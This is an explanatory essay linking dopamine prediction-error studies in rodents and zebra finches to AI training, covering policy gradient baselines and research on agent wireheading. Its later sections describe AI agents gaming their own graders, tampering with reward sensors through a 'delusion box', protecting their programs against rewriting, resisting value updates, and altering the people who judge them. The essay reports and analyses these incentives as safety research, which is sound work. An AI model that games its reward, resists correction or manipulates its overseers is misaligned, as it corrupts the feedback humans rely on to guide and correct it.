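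Owesson-White, Cheer and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic changes in accumbens dopamine correlate with learning during intracranial self-stimulation*, trained rats to press a lever for brain stimulation. A cue came at unpredictable times to signal that the lever was about to work. As the rats learned, the cue gradually triggered more dopamine release and the stimulation triggered less. When the researchers stopped rewarding the presses, the dopamine response to the cue declined, and it returned when they resumed.

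The stimulation still releases plenty of dopamine in trained rats if they have to wait between presses. In *Cue-evoked dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens shell tracks reinforcer magnitude*, Beyene, Carelli and Wightman (2010) imposed waits of 5 to 25 seconds and found clear release after each press. When the current was stronger, more dopamine was released at both the cue and the stimulation, and the rats pressed sooner. Covey and Cheer, however, found that the response to their cue depended on whether stimulation was available but not on how much of it the mouse would get. The difference may be because they stimulated only dopamine neurons, whereas a current also excites other cells.

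### Why animals keep pressing

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered self-stimulation in 1954, when they implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrodes were in certain sites, especially the septal area near the front of the brain, the rats pressed the lever again and again. One rat averaged 742 presses an hour while the lever delivered current and almost none when it didn't.

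The rats in Rodeberg and colleagues' experiment kept giving themselves reward even as their dopamine response to it fell. In their second session, they pressed at a similar rate to the first, although average dopamine release was about half as large.

The puzzle disappears if the animal chooses by value, because a fully predicted reward keeps its value, as the monkey's juice did. If pressing brings a reward of 1 and grooming brings 0.2, a practised animal predicts both rewards correctly but still values pressing five times as much as grooming.

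The errors matter only for changing these values. In the simplest learning rule, each error changes the value of an action by a fixed fraction of itself:

new value = old value + learning rate × error

The value falls only if the errors are negative. The dip after a failed stimulation is negative, so a few failures would lower the value slightly. If the lever stopped working for good, repeated negative errors would bring the value down towards zero. While the lever keeps working, the subtraction leaves the habit in place.

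Some of the dopamine also comes before the act. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier finding that when rats pressed a lever for access to another rat, dopamine in the accumbens rose when the lever appeared and again before the press. If such signals encourage an animal to act, as Beyene and colleagues' results suggest, the subtraction at the moment of reward would not remove that encouragement.

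An animal pressing for food stops when it is full because the pellet is worth less to it, even though it still predicts the pellet well. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) found no such decline when mice pressed to stimulate their dopamine neurons. When the number of presses needed for each stimulation changed, the mice adjusted their rate of pressing, as if to keep the stimulation coming at a certain rate. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how some mice, but not all, continued to stimulate these neurons even when each stimulation came with a shock to the feet.

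So an accurate prediction does little to stop an animal from relying on reward it gives itself. Satiety, the effort involved and the appeal of other activities seem more important, and direct brain stimulation is not limited by satiety, at least.

### A drug error that prediction cannot cancel

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that the brain's subtraction of expected reward fails for addictive drugs. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine through their chemistry, whether or not the user expects them. If the brain treats dopamine as a reward prediction error, it would register each dose as better than expected, however high the expectation already was.

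Redish built this into the standard learning rule by adding a term D for the dopamine that the drug produces, and by not letting the error fall below D. For a single action with no later rewards, his rule becomes

error = the larger of (reward − value + D) and D

Without the lower limit, the drug would act like any larger reward. Suppose food and the drug each bring an ordinary reward of 1, the drug adds D = 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.5. The table gives the error on each trial, then the value after that trial.

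| Trial | Food | Drug, if prediction can cancel D | Drug, in Redish's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 1.40 → 0.70 | 1.40 → 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 → 0.88 | 0.35 → 1.23 | 0.40 → 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.13 → 0.94 | 0.18 → 1.31 | 0.40 → 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.06 → 0.97 | 0.09 → 1.36 | 0.40 → 1.65 |

On the third trial, the ordinary calculation gives 1 − 1.05 + 0.4 = 0.35. This is below the limit, so the error is set to 0.4 instead. From then on, the value rises by 0.2 with every dose. After 50 doses it is 10.65, while food has settled at 1 and a drug whose effect can be cancelled by prediction has settled at 1.4. The drug's value would eventually exceed any fixed penalty for taking it and the value of any fixed alternative. This would explain why some users persist even as the consequences get worse.

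The results from mice count against applying this rule to direct stimulation. In Redish's model, the error should be D when a well-trained mouse stimulates its own dopamine neurons, and also when the stimulation is passive and unexpected, since there is then no prediction to subtract. Both should therefore release the same amount of dopamine, but the amounts differed in all nine of Hollon and colleagues' mice. Cocaine may still behave as Redish proposed, because it slows the removal of dopamine after release, and inhibiting the neurons may do less to counteract that.

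### The blocking experiments

Redish's model makes a testable prediction about drug rewards. Suppose a rat learns that a tone comes with food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The rat usually learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and no error is left to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. If the reward is a drug instead of food, the error in Redish's model never falls below D, so the light should gain value on every trial and blocking should fail.

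Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007, in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. Some rats first learned to associate one stimulus with cocaine. When a second stimulus was added, they learned less about it than rats without the earlier training did. Blocking had occurred, so the rats' learning about cocaine did seem to depend on how well they could already predict it.

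In a more direct test in 2010, Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for large doses of cocaine, then cut the dose on one of them. In Redish's model, a smaller dose still produces a positive error, so the value of that lever should have kept rising, only more slowly. Instead, the rats' preference for that lever fell. They had learned that the dose was worse than expected, as they would have with food.

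Results for nicotine were more mixed. In 2014, Jaffe and colleagues reported no blocking in the rats that responded most for nicotine. This fits the idea that some animals can't cancel the drug's signal, and it might help explain why only some users become dependent. But the lack of blocking in these rats could have other causes, such as greater attention to new stimuli.

Stimulating dopamine neurons can overcome blocking, at least for a time. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) taught rats that a sound predicted sucrose, then added a light and stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons when the sucrose arrived. The rats learned about the light, which they would otherwise have largely ignored because the sound already predicted the sucrose. This is strong evidence that a burst of dopamine can act as a prediction error and cause learning. The experiment doesn't show that the burst would keep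 doing so, because the rats had little time to learn to expect the stimulation.

The cocaine experiments therefore rule out the strict version of Redish's model, in which the value of a drug can only rise. A weaker version, in which prediction cancels part of the drug's effect, remains possible. The value would then level off, but higher than the drug's ordinary reward would justify. The middle column of the table shows this pattern, as do the mice that still released some dopamine after days of self-stimulation.

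### Why imagining a reward does not replace getting it

Imagining a meal takes less effort than pressing a lever, and the thought can be pleasant. If the brain treated imagined food as real food, an animal that could imagine it vividly enough might starve. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also develops theories of human motivation, offers a hypothesis about why this doesn't happen in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). The part about imagination rests more on argument than on experiments.

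Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex and striatum. It builds a model of the world, produces thoughts and plans, and learns to predict how good each will be. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its circuits, which receive their own information about taste, pain and the state of the body.

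When a person thinks of cake, the learning part predicts something good. The steering part can provisionally accept that prediction, so the person feels drawn to the cake and may start to salivate. But imagination can't produce the signals from the tongue and gut that would confirm the prediction. If those signals don't arrive, the steering part overrides the prediction, and the learning part adjusts.

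The learning rule from the lever example shows how this could work. Suppose an idle daydream of cake starts with a value of 0.8, no reward follows, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first error is −0.8, and the value falls to 0.4. After two more daydreams it is 0.1. A thought of cake that leads to getting some from the kitchen keeps its value, because real cake follows. The brain would have to distinguish planning to get the cake from picturing it, or each idle daydream would also weaken the plan.

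On this account, an imagined reward loses its appeal because a separate source of information fails to confirm it, not because the brain produced it. The brain therefore doesn't need an efference copy of its own thoughts. The dip in dopamine after a failed press is a similar correction, but it followed a real action with a known outcome, so it supports this account only indirectly.

People's behaviour also suggests that the correction is incomplete. Many return to the same daydreams for years and enjoy stories about things that will never happen to them. Byrnes could answer that such thoughts bring other real rewards, such as relief from boredom or a feeling of being admired. But assuming a hidden reward behind every persistent fantasy would make the hypothesis hard to test.

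In *Thought for Food* (2010), Carey Morewedge, Young Eun Huh and Joachim Vosgerau asked people to imagine eating either 3 or 30 chocolate sweets, one at a time, and then offered them a bowl of real ones. Those who had imagined eating 30 ate fewer than those who had imagined eating 3. Repeated imagining had reduced their appetite for the sweets, much as repeated eating does, although no food had reached the tongue or the gut.

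## How do songbirds learn from their own judgement?

Only male zebra finches sing. Early in life, a young male memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father. He then practises, often alone, and adjusts his notes and rhythm until they match what he remembers. He gets no food for singing well or punishment for singing badly, but rewards himself according to his own judgement of his song. Within about three months of hatching, he has turned his early babble into a recognisable copy of the tutor's song.

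### A dopamine response to a wrong note

Whether a note is good or bad depends on which note the singer was trying to produce. To study the bird's own judgement, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made it sound to adult finches as if they had made mistakes in their singing. A computer recognised one chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, on a little under half of the renditions, played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over it.

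The birds seemed to treat the snippet as a mistake in their own singing. They began to sing a syllable higher when the computer distorted only its low-pitched versions, and lower when the computer distorted the high-pitched ones.

The researchers recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. Seventeen responded to the distortion, all in the same way. About 60 milliseconds after the snippet began, their firing dropped by an average of 75 percent. When the bird sang the syllable and no snippet came, their firing rose by an average of 77 percent at the moment when the drop would have come. The bird heard only its usual song then, so the rise must have depended on an expectation that the syllable would sound wrong.

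Fourteen of the recorded neurons could be traced to Area X, a region of the basal ganglia that birds need for learning song. Thirteen of these fourteen showed the response. The pattern has the same form as the reward prediction error:

performance error = quality heard − quality predicted for that syllable

To test the second term, the researchers gave ten birds two target syllables and distorted one much more often than the other. If an intact syllable has a quality of 1 and a distorted one 0, a syllable's predicted quality is the share of its renditions that the bird hears intact.

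| | Syllable distorted about half the time | Syllable distorted about a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted quality | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Error when intact | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Measured firing when intact | +67% | +22% |
| Error when distorted | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Measured firing when distorted | −59% | −63% |

The bursts fit the formula well, since an intact syllable produced a burst about three times as large when the bird was used to hearing it spoiled. The dips were about the same size for both syllables, which does not fit the formula, so the evidence for subtraction comes from the bursts. This mismatch is not peculiar to song, because dopamine dips also vary only weakly with expectation when animals work for food or juice.

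When the researchers played distorted and intact song to birds that were not singing, the neurons responded alike to both. This suggests that the neurons' responses during singing don't simply reflect dislike of the snippet and relief when it doesn't come. The birds also moved in the same way after distorted and intact syllables, so movement can't explain the difference in the neurons' responses during singing.

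The birds were singing as well as before, and the experimenters had added the errors. The prediction therefore follows the quality the bird hears, whether or not the bird caused it. Hershberger's objection to efference copies applies here, because the noise comes from outside but accompanies the bird's own act. In ordinary life, nobody plays noise over a finch's song, so what the finch hears closely matches what it sang.

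Artificial noise may also be a poor substitute for real mistakes. Gadagkar and the computational neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall later studied the natural variation in adult song (Simons Foundation, 2023). In a 2022 paper with Duffy and others, they reported that dopamine neurons also respond to these small fluctuations in song quality.

### Where the prediction comes from

To compute this error, the dopamine neurons need information about how the syllable sounded and a prediction based on how well it usually goes. In *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of that prediction in the ventral pallidum. In mammals, researchers associate this region with wanting and enjoying food and drugs.

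The researchers first destroyed the region in six juveniles. As adults, these birds sang poorer copies of their tutors' songs than seven birds given a sham operation. They then recorded from the region in singing adults, again distorting one syllable. Of the 128 neurons the researchers tested, 31 responded to the distortion, about half by firing more and half by firing less. Ten of the 31 also had a distinct response when an expected distortion did not occur.

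The best evidence for a prediction comes from ten neurons that the researchers could trace to the dopamine area. Five of them fired least just before the distortion might begin, compared with 12 of 92 other neurons. This dip can't be a response to the sound that follows it, so these neurons may carry the expected quality of the coming syllable.

Ten neurons is a small sample, though, and the ventral pallidum also sends the dopamine area several other error-related signals, some with opposite signs. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how the dopamine area turns this mixture into one consistent response. A more decisive test would be to remove that region and see whether dopamine neurons still fire more for a syllable that usually goes wrong.

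To make a prediction for each syllable, the brain must also keep track of where it is in the song. The ventral pallidum receives input from a motor area that sends song commands towards the vocal muscles, and from a part of the thalamus that carries precise timing information. Chen and colleagues suggest that one or both of these inputs mark the position. If the motor area's input does, it would be an efference copy that the brain uses to recall how well this part of the song has been going, rather than to predict a sensation as in touch.

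### Young birds practising alone

Two papers published in Nature on the same day in March 2025 examined dopamine in juvenile finches, which, unlike adults, are still learning their song. One of them, *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025), measured dopamine in the song region of the basal ganglia with a protein that glows when dopamine is present. The birds were young males, each kept in its own soundproof room.

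Each bird sang thousands of renditions, so the researchers used software to score them. *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024) describes the score as an estimate of the bird's age based on the sound of a syllable. The researchers counted a rendition as good if it sounded like the song of an older bird.

Dopamine rose whenever a bird sang, well or badly. It rose further when the rendition was better than usual for the bird's age, according to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025). Qi found this difference when she compared the most mature tenth of renditions with the least mature tenth, and also when she compared each rendition with the average for its session. The second result is consistent with the bird updating its prediction as it improves. When she blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the region, the birds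 sang as much as before but improved more slowly.

The general rise in dopamine during singing seems to have a separate cause. Qi and colleagues found that the brain area that times the song also acts on the basal ganglia through the transmitter acetylcholine, which makes dopamine fibres there release more dopamine. The command to sing therefore increases dopamine, whereas a mouse's lever press triggers inhibition that reduces it. Blocking the acetylcholine signal also slowed learning, but the signal did not vary with the quality of the song.

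*Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) reports another pattern that is hard to interpret as a judgement of quality. In adults, dopamine in Area X peaks as the bird begins a motif, the sequence of syllables that it repeats, when it has heard almost nothing to evaluate. A finch may therefore get some dopamine just for singing. That could help explain why it practises so much, but the bird can't learn which renditions to repeat from a reward it gets equally for good and bad ones.

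Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues wrote the second Nature paper, *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*. They recorded dopamine in juveniles as the mature song took shape, according to the University of Washington's *Fairhall lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study*. Dopamine rose after renditions that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its recent attempts had been, and fell after renditions that were further away. It also predicted how the song would change.

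Both papers have since been corrected. A file conversion had cut off the loudest parts of the sound in 15.9 percent of Kasdin and colleagues' audio. They repeated all their analyses with the original recordings, and the *Author Correction* reports that the conclusions stand. In the other paper, two panels of a figure had matched some syllables' length and loudness with the wrong dopamine measurements, according to its *Author Correction*. Those panels matter because longer and louder syllables also came with more dopamine in Qi's thesis, so part of the apparent response to quality could be a response to how vigorously the bird sang.

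A larger limitation is that the main measures in both studies compare a rendition with the bird's own development, not with the tutor's song. If dopamine strengthens what the bird has just sung, the renditions followed by the most dopamine will tend to become the adult song, whatever standard the bird is using. The two studies are therefore good evidence that a self-generated signal guides learning, but weaker evidence that the signal measures how well the song matches the tutor's.

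### How a memory could become a standard

A songbird might store a recording of its tutor's song and compare each attempt with it. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong et al., 2025) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which a single circuit both memorises the song and detects errors by learning to cancel it.

While the young bird listens, the circuit receives the sound along with timing signals from the area that will later control singing. Its connections change until the timing signals cancel the response to the tutor's song. When the bird practises, the same timing signals cancel the tutor's song from what the bird hears:

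error = own song as heard − tutor's song as remembered

The finch cancels sound much as the mormyrid fish cancels its own electric pulse, except that the finch subtracts the sound it should have made. A wrong note therefore leaves a signal, while a perfect copy leaves almost none. Gong and colleagues note that the bird presumably still hears a perfect copy, because the cancellation happens in an error-detecting circuit rather than in its hearing as a whole.

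Researchers simulated four versions of the circuit and compared them with recordings from the auditory forebrain of adult finches. The best match was the version that learned through its inhibitory neurons. In the recordings, a few neurons responded more when white noise covered the bird's song, and a larger group responded more after the bird had lost its hearing. Subtracting the prediction from the sound would explain the second result, since a deaf bird still makes the prediction but has no sound for it to cancel.

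The researchers then used the size of the error as a negative reward for a simple learning program that built syllables from ready-made pieces of sound. With three of the four circuits, including the best-fitting one, the program learned to reproduce all the tutor's syllables. Producing song with real muscles is much harder, so the result shows only that the error contains enough information to learn from.

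Early in the simulated training, the circuit's response was smallest when there was no sound. A bird that tried to minimise this error signal would do best by staying silent. As the circuit learned the tutor's song, the minimum moved from silence towards the song. The error signal is therefore useful only once the bird has heard enough of the tutor.

The researchers also switched off the circuit's learning before testing its response to errors. If the circuit had kept learning while the bird practised, it would probably have begun to cancel the bird's mistakes as well as the tutor's notes, until bad singing produced no error signal. The paper does not test this, but it suggests that a real finch must stop updating its standard, or at least update it much more slowly than its song.

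### Why the bird does not approve of everything

A finch judges its song by a standard that comes from another bird, which is the clearest obstacle to skipping months of practice by judging every attempt to be perfect. *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation in zebra finches* compares birds with different access to a tutor. Those that lived with the tutor throughout, or met the same tutor again, had an average similarity score of 65.2. Birds that first met a tutor after day 45 scored 51.7, and birds that heard only recordings scored 48.4.

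These experiments show that the result depends on what the bird heard from outside. They do not show that a fixed memory keeps the bird from judging itself leniently. Showing that would require changing the memory during practice. But the anatomy makes the idea plausible. According to Chen and colleagues, auditory areas respond to distorted feedback, but the areas that produce the song do not. The resulting dopamine signal goes to Area X, where it can change how the bird sings. None of these studies found that the signal also changes the tutor memory, whereas a language model that learns from its own grades may change how it grades as well as how it answers.

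Predicting quality gives the bird more limited protection against rating itself too generously. If it rated every attempt at 1, its prediction would soon rise to 1, and each error would be 1 − 1 = 0. Undeserved approval would then stop producing bursts of dopamine, but the song would also stop improving. The subtraction doesn't correct a bad standard either. If the bird rates a wrong note at 0.9 when it expects 0.5, the error is +0.4, and it learns the wrong note. Gadagkar and colleagues' experiment with two syllables tested the subtraction, but its effect on a lenient bird is an inference from the formula.

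A male gets outside feedback again when he courts a female. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (2023), Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues distorted the songs of adult males singing alone or to a female. The female's presence reduced the average difference in dopamine between distorted and intact syllables from 7.4 to 3.4, on a scale based on the signal's normal variation. The bursts after intact syllables shrank by 64 percent on average, and the dips after distorted ones shrank by 27 percent, though the change in the dips varied widely between recordings.

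Dopamine in Area X now responded to the female instead. Her calls raised it by an average of 4.5 on the same kind of scale when the male was singing, but by only 1.9 when he was silent. Knocks, the distorting sound and recordings of female calls had no reliable effect, so dopamine did not respond to just any noise during the song. In a neighbouring part of the striatum, her calls had the same small effect whether or not he was singing.

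These results show that the male's dopamine system gives less weight to his own errors when a female listener is present. Roeser and colleagues did not test whether her calls changed his later singing, so the results don't show that the calls correct his standard. Her feedback also can't explain how a juvenile learns alone in a soundproof room, but it may work over generations. If females respond less to poor copies, males that are too easily satisfied with their own songs will leave fewer offspring, and selection will favour birds that judge themselves strictly.

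## What does subtracting predicted reward do to a learning agent?

Dopamine in both the mouse and the finch reflects the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. Many AI training algorithms similarly subtract expected reward from actual reward. Whether this changes what an agent ends up doing depends on whether the expected reward is for the situation as a whole, for the particular action, or only for the part of the reward that the agent gives itself.

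### Why a baseline makes no difference on average

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. The policy gives each action a a probability π(a), which depends on adjustable numbers called θ (theta). The agent acts, receives a reward r, and changes θ by a small multiple of

(r − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here b is the baseline and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ that increases a quantity fastest, so changing θ in the direction of ∇ log π(a) makes the chosen action more likely. The action therefore becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

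If b is the same for every action, its average effect is zero. To find that average, weight each action by its probability and add up the results:

sum of π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × sum of ∇π(a) = b × ∇(sum of π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇ log π(a) equals ∇π(a) divided by π(a), so the weight π(a) cancels. This leaves the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because they add up to 1 for every θ.

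The baseline can depend on the situation and the agent's past experience, but not on the action the agent is about to take. A good baseline makes updates less erratic, so the agent needs fewer trials to learn the same thing.

### Self-praise and work

The following example and its conclusions are a thought experiment, not a published result. An agent can work, which earns a reward of 0.6 from an outside check, or praise itself, which earns 1.0 from its own grader. It currently does each half the time. The probability of self-praise is the logistic function of a single parameter θ, so it increases as θ rises. If π(a) is the probability of action a, then ∇ log π(a) is currently +0.5 for self-praise and −0.5 for work.

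If the agent subtracts nothing, self-praise changes θ by 1.0 × 0.5 = +0.5 and work changes it by 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The average change is +0.1, so the agent drifts towards self-praise. The table compares this with three kinds of subtraction.

| What the agent subtracts | Remainder for self-praise | Remainder for work | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.10 |
| A baseline of 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.10 |
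| The expected reward of each action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the predicted self-grade | 0 | 0.6 | −0.15 |

With the baseline of 0.8, every trial raises θ by exactly 0.1, whichever action the agent takes, so the agent learns more steadily but still learns to praise itself.

Subtracting the expected reward of each action breaks the proof, because b now differs between actions. The agent has nothing left to learn from, so its policy stops changing. This would happen even if the agent already spent 90 percent of its time on self-praise. A mouse that chooses by stored values can keep pressing its lever after its prediction errors vanish, but a policy gradient agent has no stored values to guide its choices.

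The finch's subtraction is closer to an ordinary baseline. The bird predicts the same reward for good and bad renditions of a syllable, so subtracting the prediction preserves the difference in reward between them.

Only the kind of subtraction in the last row shifts the agent towards work, and none of the animal experiments demonstrated it. In Hollon and colleagues' mice, the damping applied to earned food as well as to direct stimulation.

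### Knowing which reward is one's own

To subtract only its own grade, the agent must know which part of its reward came from that grade. The example gives the agent this information, but a real learning algorithm may receive a single number that combines a test score with the model's own grade.

Distinguishing reward for work from self-praise requires information from something the agent doesn't control, such as a separate channel for outside reward. Otherwise the agent can gain by labelling its own praise as outside reward, which would make self-praise worth 1.0 again. Predictability can't distinguish the two rewards, because a practised agent can predict both equally well. If the predictor learns from the total reward, it will subtract the 0.6 for work too, and all learning will stop. An efference copy wouldn't distinguish them either, because a command from the agent precedes both.

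Even with perfect labels, subtracting predicted reward removes honest judgement along with flattery. If the grader correctly gives a good draft 0.9 and a bad draft 0.3, and a predictor anticipates both grades, the subtraction leaves zero reward for each draft and the agent learns nothing from them. Subtracting the average grade of 0.6 from both would preserve the difference between the drafts, but that is an ordinary baseline, and it would also preserve flattery.

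A predictor also takes time to learn. Suppose that each time the agent tries one kind of self-praise, the predictor closes a tenth of the gap between its prediction and the grade. The reward left after subtraction is 1.0, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59 on successive tries, so self-praise yields more than work for the first five. A new kind of self-praise, such as another phrase that the grader overrates, starts at 1.0 again. The agent can therefore get more reward than it would from work by switching to a new trick whenever the old one starts to yield less than work. A faster predictor makes each trick stop working sooner, but the first use of a new trick still yields the full 1.0.

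Random grades would not be rewarding in this way, because the remainders cancel out on average. If the grader tosses a coin to give 0 or 1, the prediction settles at 0.5, and the remainder is +0.5 as often as −0.5.

### The delusion box

An agent that plans ahead might discover that it could control the source of its reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) explores this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent writes a program for the box, and this program can replace any incoming observation, including the reward.

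Ring and Orseau considered idealised agents based on AIXI, a theoretical design that no real computer could run exactly. One type maximises the reward it observes. Using the box, it can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be its confidence that the box exists and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is then worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box once

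p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 71 percent. Exploring the world can raise the agent's confidence above that. Subtracting 0.8 from the reward for both plans would not help, because the difference between their rewards would stay the same.

A second type of agent pursues a goal that its designers have defined in terms of observations, so it uses the box to show itself whatever counts as success. A third type earns its reward by predicting observations correctly, so it shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Both must replace their real observations to do this, while the reward maximiser only has to change the reward and can still see everything else.

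That makes the reward maximiser potentially more dangerous than a rat that neglects food for a lever. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. The agent can collect the maximum reward while its program stays intact, so its best plan is to protect that program. They argue that, in a simplified case, it would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

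The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which gains when an observation rules out a world it considered possible. The agent wrote the box's program, so the box's output can't help it distinguish between worlds that contain such a box, and constant use of the box would hide the observations that could. Ring and Orseau don't mention efference copies, but their reasoning resembles the fly's subtraction, since a signal that the agent's own command fully explains gives the agent no new information.

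Their arguments are not full proofs, and this one assumes that deterministic programs can describe every possible world. Such worlds contain no pure chance. In a world that does, noise attracts agents of this type, as Orseau and others found in 2013, according to Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*

### Caring about the world instead of the signal

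Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied that an agent need not define success by what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. A film of happy dogs would change what he sees without changing what he believes about his own dogs.

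His agent first uses its whole history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of the world. It then calculates its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, from the states in that model:

utility = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × value of the state)

In one of his two worked examples, a variable the agent can observe keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it guesses the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it used a delusion box to make every guess look correct, it would lose track of the real variable, and its average would fall to 0.5.

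The argument works because the agent has learned how its actions affect its observations. When it switches on the box, its model attributes the new observations to the box, so they don't count as evidence about the variable. Hibbard points out that the calculation must include the agent's actions as well as its observations. In effect, the agent needs a record of its own commands to know which observations it caused, although Hibbard doesn't compare this to the efference copy.

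He also shows that such an agent would not rewrite its utility function to make delusion attractive, provided it only makes strict improvements. It would judge the rewrite by its current utility function, under which delusion is a loss.

The two examples make the case look stronger than it is, because they directly reward the agent for knowing something. If utility depended only on whether the dogs were happy, accurate observations would matter only when they helped the agent look after the dogs. The box would not raise such an agent's utility, but it might not lower it either. Hibbard acknowledges a related limit. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from continued observation.

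A more serious problem is that the reward sensor is also part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) separates the state of the sensor from the rest of the world. If utility depends only on the rest, the agent has no direct reason to tamper with the sensor. But an agent whose utility function refers to the sensor's reading has an incentive to tamper with the sensor, even though it evaluates a model of the world and not its observations. Hibbard's argument therefore depends on whether the designers can make the utility function refer to the right things.

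This becomes harder if the agent has to learn from rewards what its designers value. The hypothesis that they value the number on the sensor fits every reward the agent receives, including those it has faked. Experience can't rule it out, so the designers have to make the agent treat it as improbable from the start.

Everitt and Hutter also propose a test for faked rewards. The agent makes two predictions of the reward for each action, one from its knowledge of how the sensor will behave and another from its beliefs about what the designers value. It may take only actions for which the two predictions match. Suppose a chess program doesn't yet know which positions count as a win, a draw or a loss. Its beliefs about the designers might give rewards of 1, 0 and −1 a probability of one third each, but if it jams the sensor, it can expect a reward of 1 with certainty. The two predictions differ,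 so the program may not jam the sensor.

This rule doesn't require anyone to label the agent's rewards as self-generated or external. But the designers must ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that in general. Their proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

Hibbard later connected his proposal to self-stimulation in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). It describes the delusion box as a precise analogy to the rat's electrode when the agent maximises reward. Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine because he predicts, from his model of the world, that it would stop him caring about his health and his wife. This may well be his reason, but many people foresee the harm and take drugs anyway. He also notes that the agent needs an accurate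 model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot themselves, which is a more urgent danger than wireheading.

### When people are the judges

If human approval determines an agent's utility, the agent can gain approval by changing the people who give it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014, updated 2015) illustrates this with a machine that operates on a man's brain so that he will reward it whether or not it helps.

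The simplest remedy is for the agent to evaluate the future using its model of present-day people, not the judgments of future people, whom it might have altered. But human values also change for good reasons, so designers would want to update the model from time to time. An agent that planned everything by the old values might try to prevent the update.

Hibbard's answer is a self-modelling agent. It looks back over its history, calculates the value of what followed each action, and learns to predict the values its own procedure will assign to new actions, rather than planning by simulating the future. This also lets it learn the value of extra computing power from experience, which it couldn't work out in advance without already having that power.

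For each past action, the judges are the people as they were just before it. This isn't enough on its own, because an action that makes people easier to please will raise the scores of later actions. Hibbard therefore adds a filter. The agent compares how people before and after the action would rate the same outcomes:

difference = rating by people after the action − rating by people before it

Suppose people would have rated the results 0.4 before the action but rate them 0.9 afterwards. Because the rating rose by 0.5, the agent records a value of 0 for the action instead of 0.4. Recording 0.4 would only remove the gain from changing people's minds, whereas the lower value teaches the agent to avoid such actions.

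Only the filter provides protection here. The self-model predicts the agent's scores, but the agent uses those predictions to choose actions and never subtracts them. Without the filter, an accurate self-model would make the agent better at finding people it could alter.

The filter compares people before and after an action, rather than with and without it, so it can penalise the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. In its strictest form, it would also penalise teaching someone to enjoy music. Hibbard offers looser versions that allow some increases if decreases offset them, but a manipulative agent might exploit this. He acknowledges that his proof about agents keeping their utility functions does not extend to self-modelling agents.

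### Curiosity and the noisy television

For a curious agent, damping the effects of its own actions can be an advantage. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the error in its own predictions:

reward = size of (next observation − predicted observation)

When such an agent first presses a light switch, it does not predict the light, so the press earns a reward. After a few presses, it predicts the light correctly and the reward disappears. Unlike the frozen policy gradient agent, it can still earn reward from anything it has not yet learned to predict, so it has a reason to try other things.

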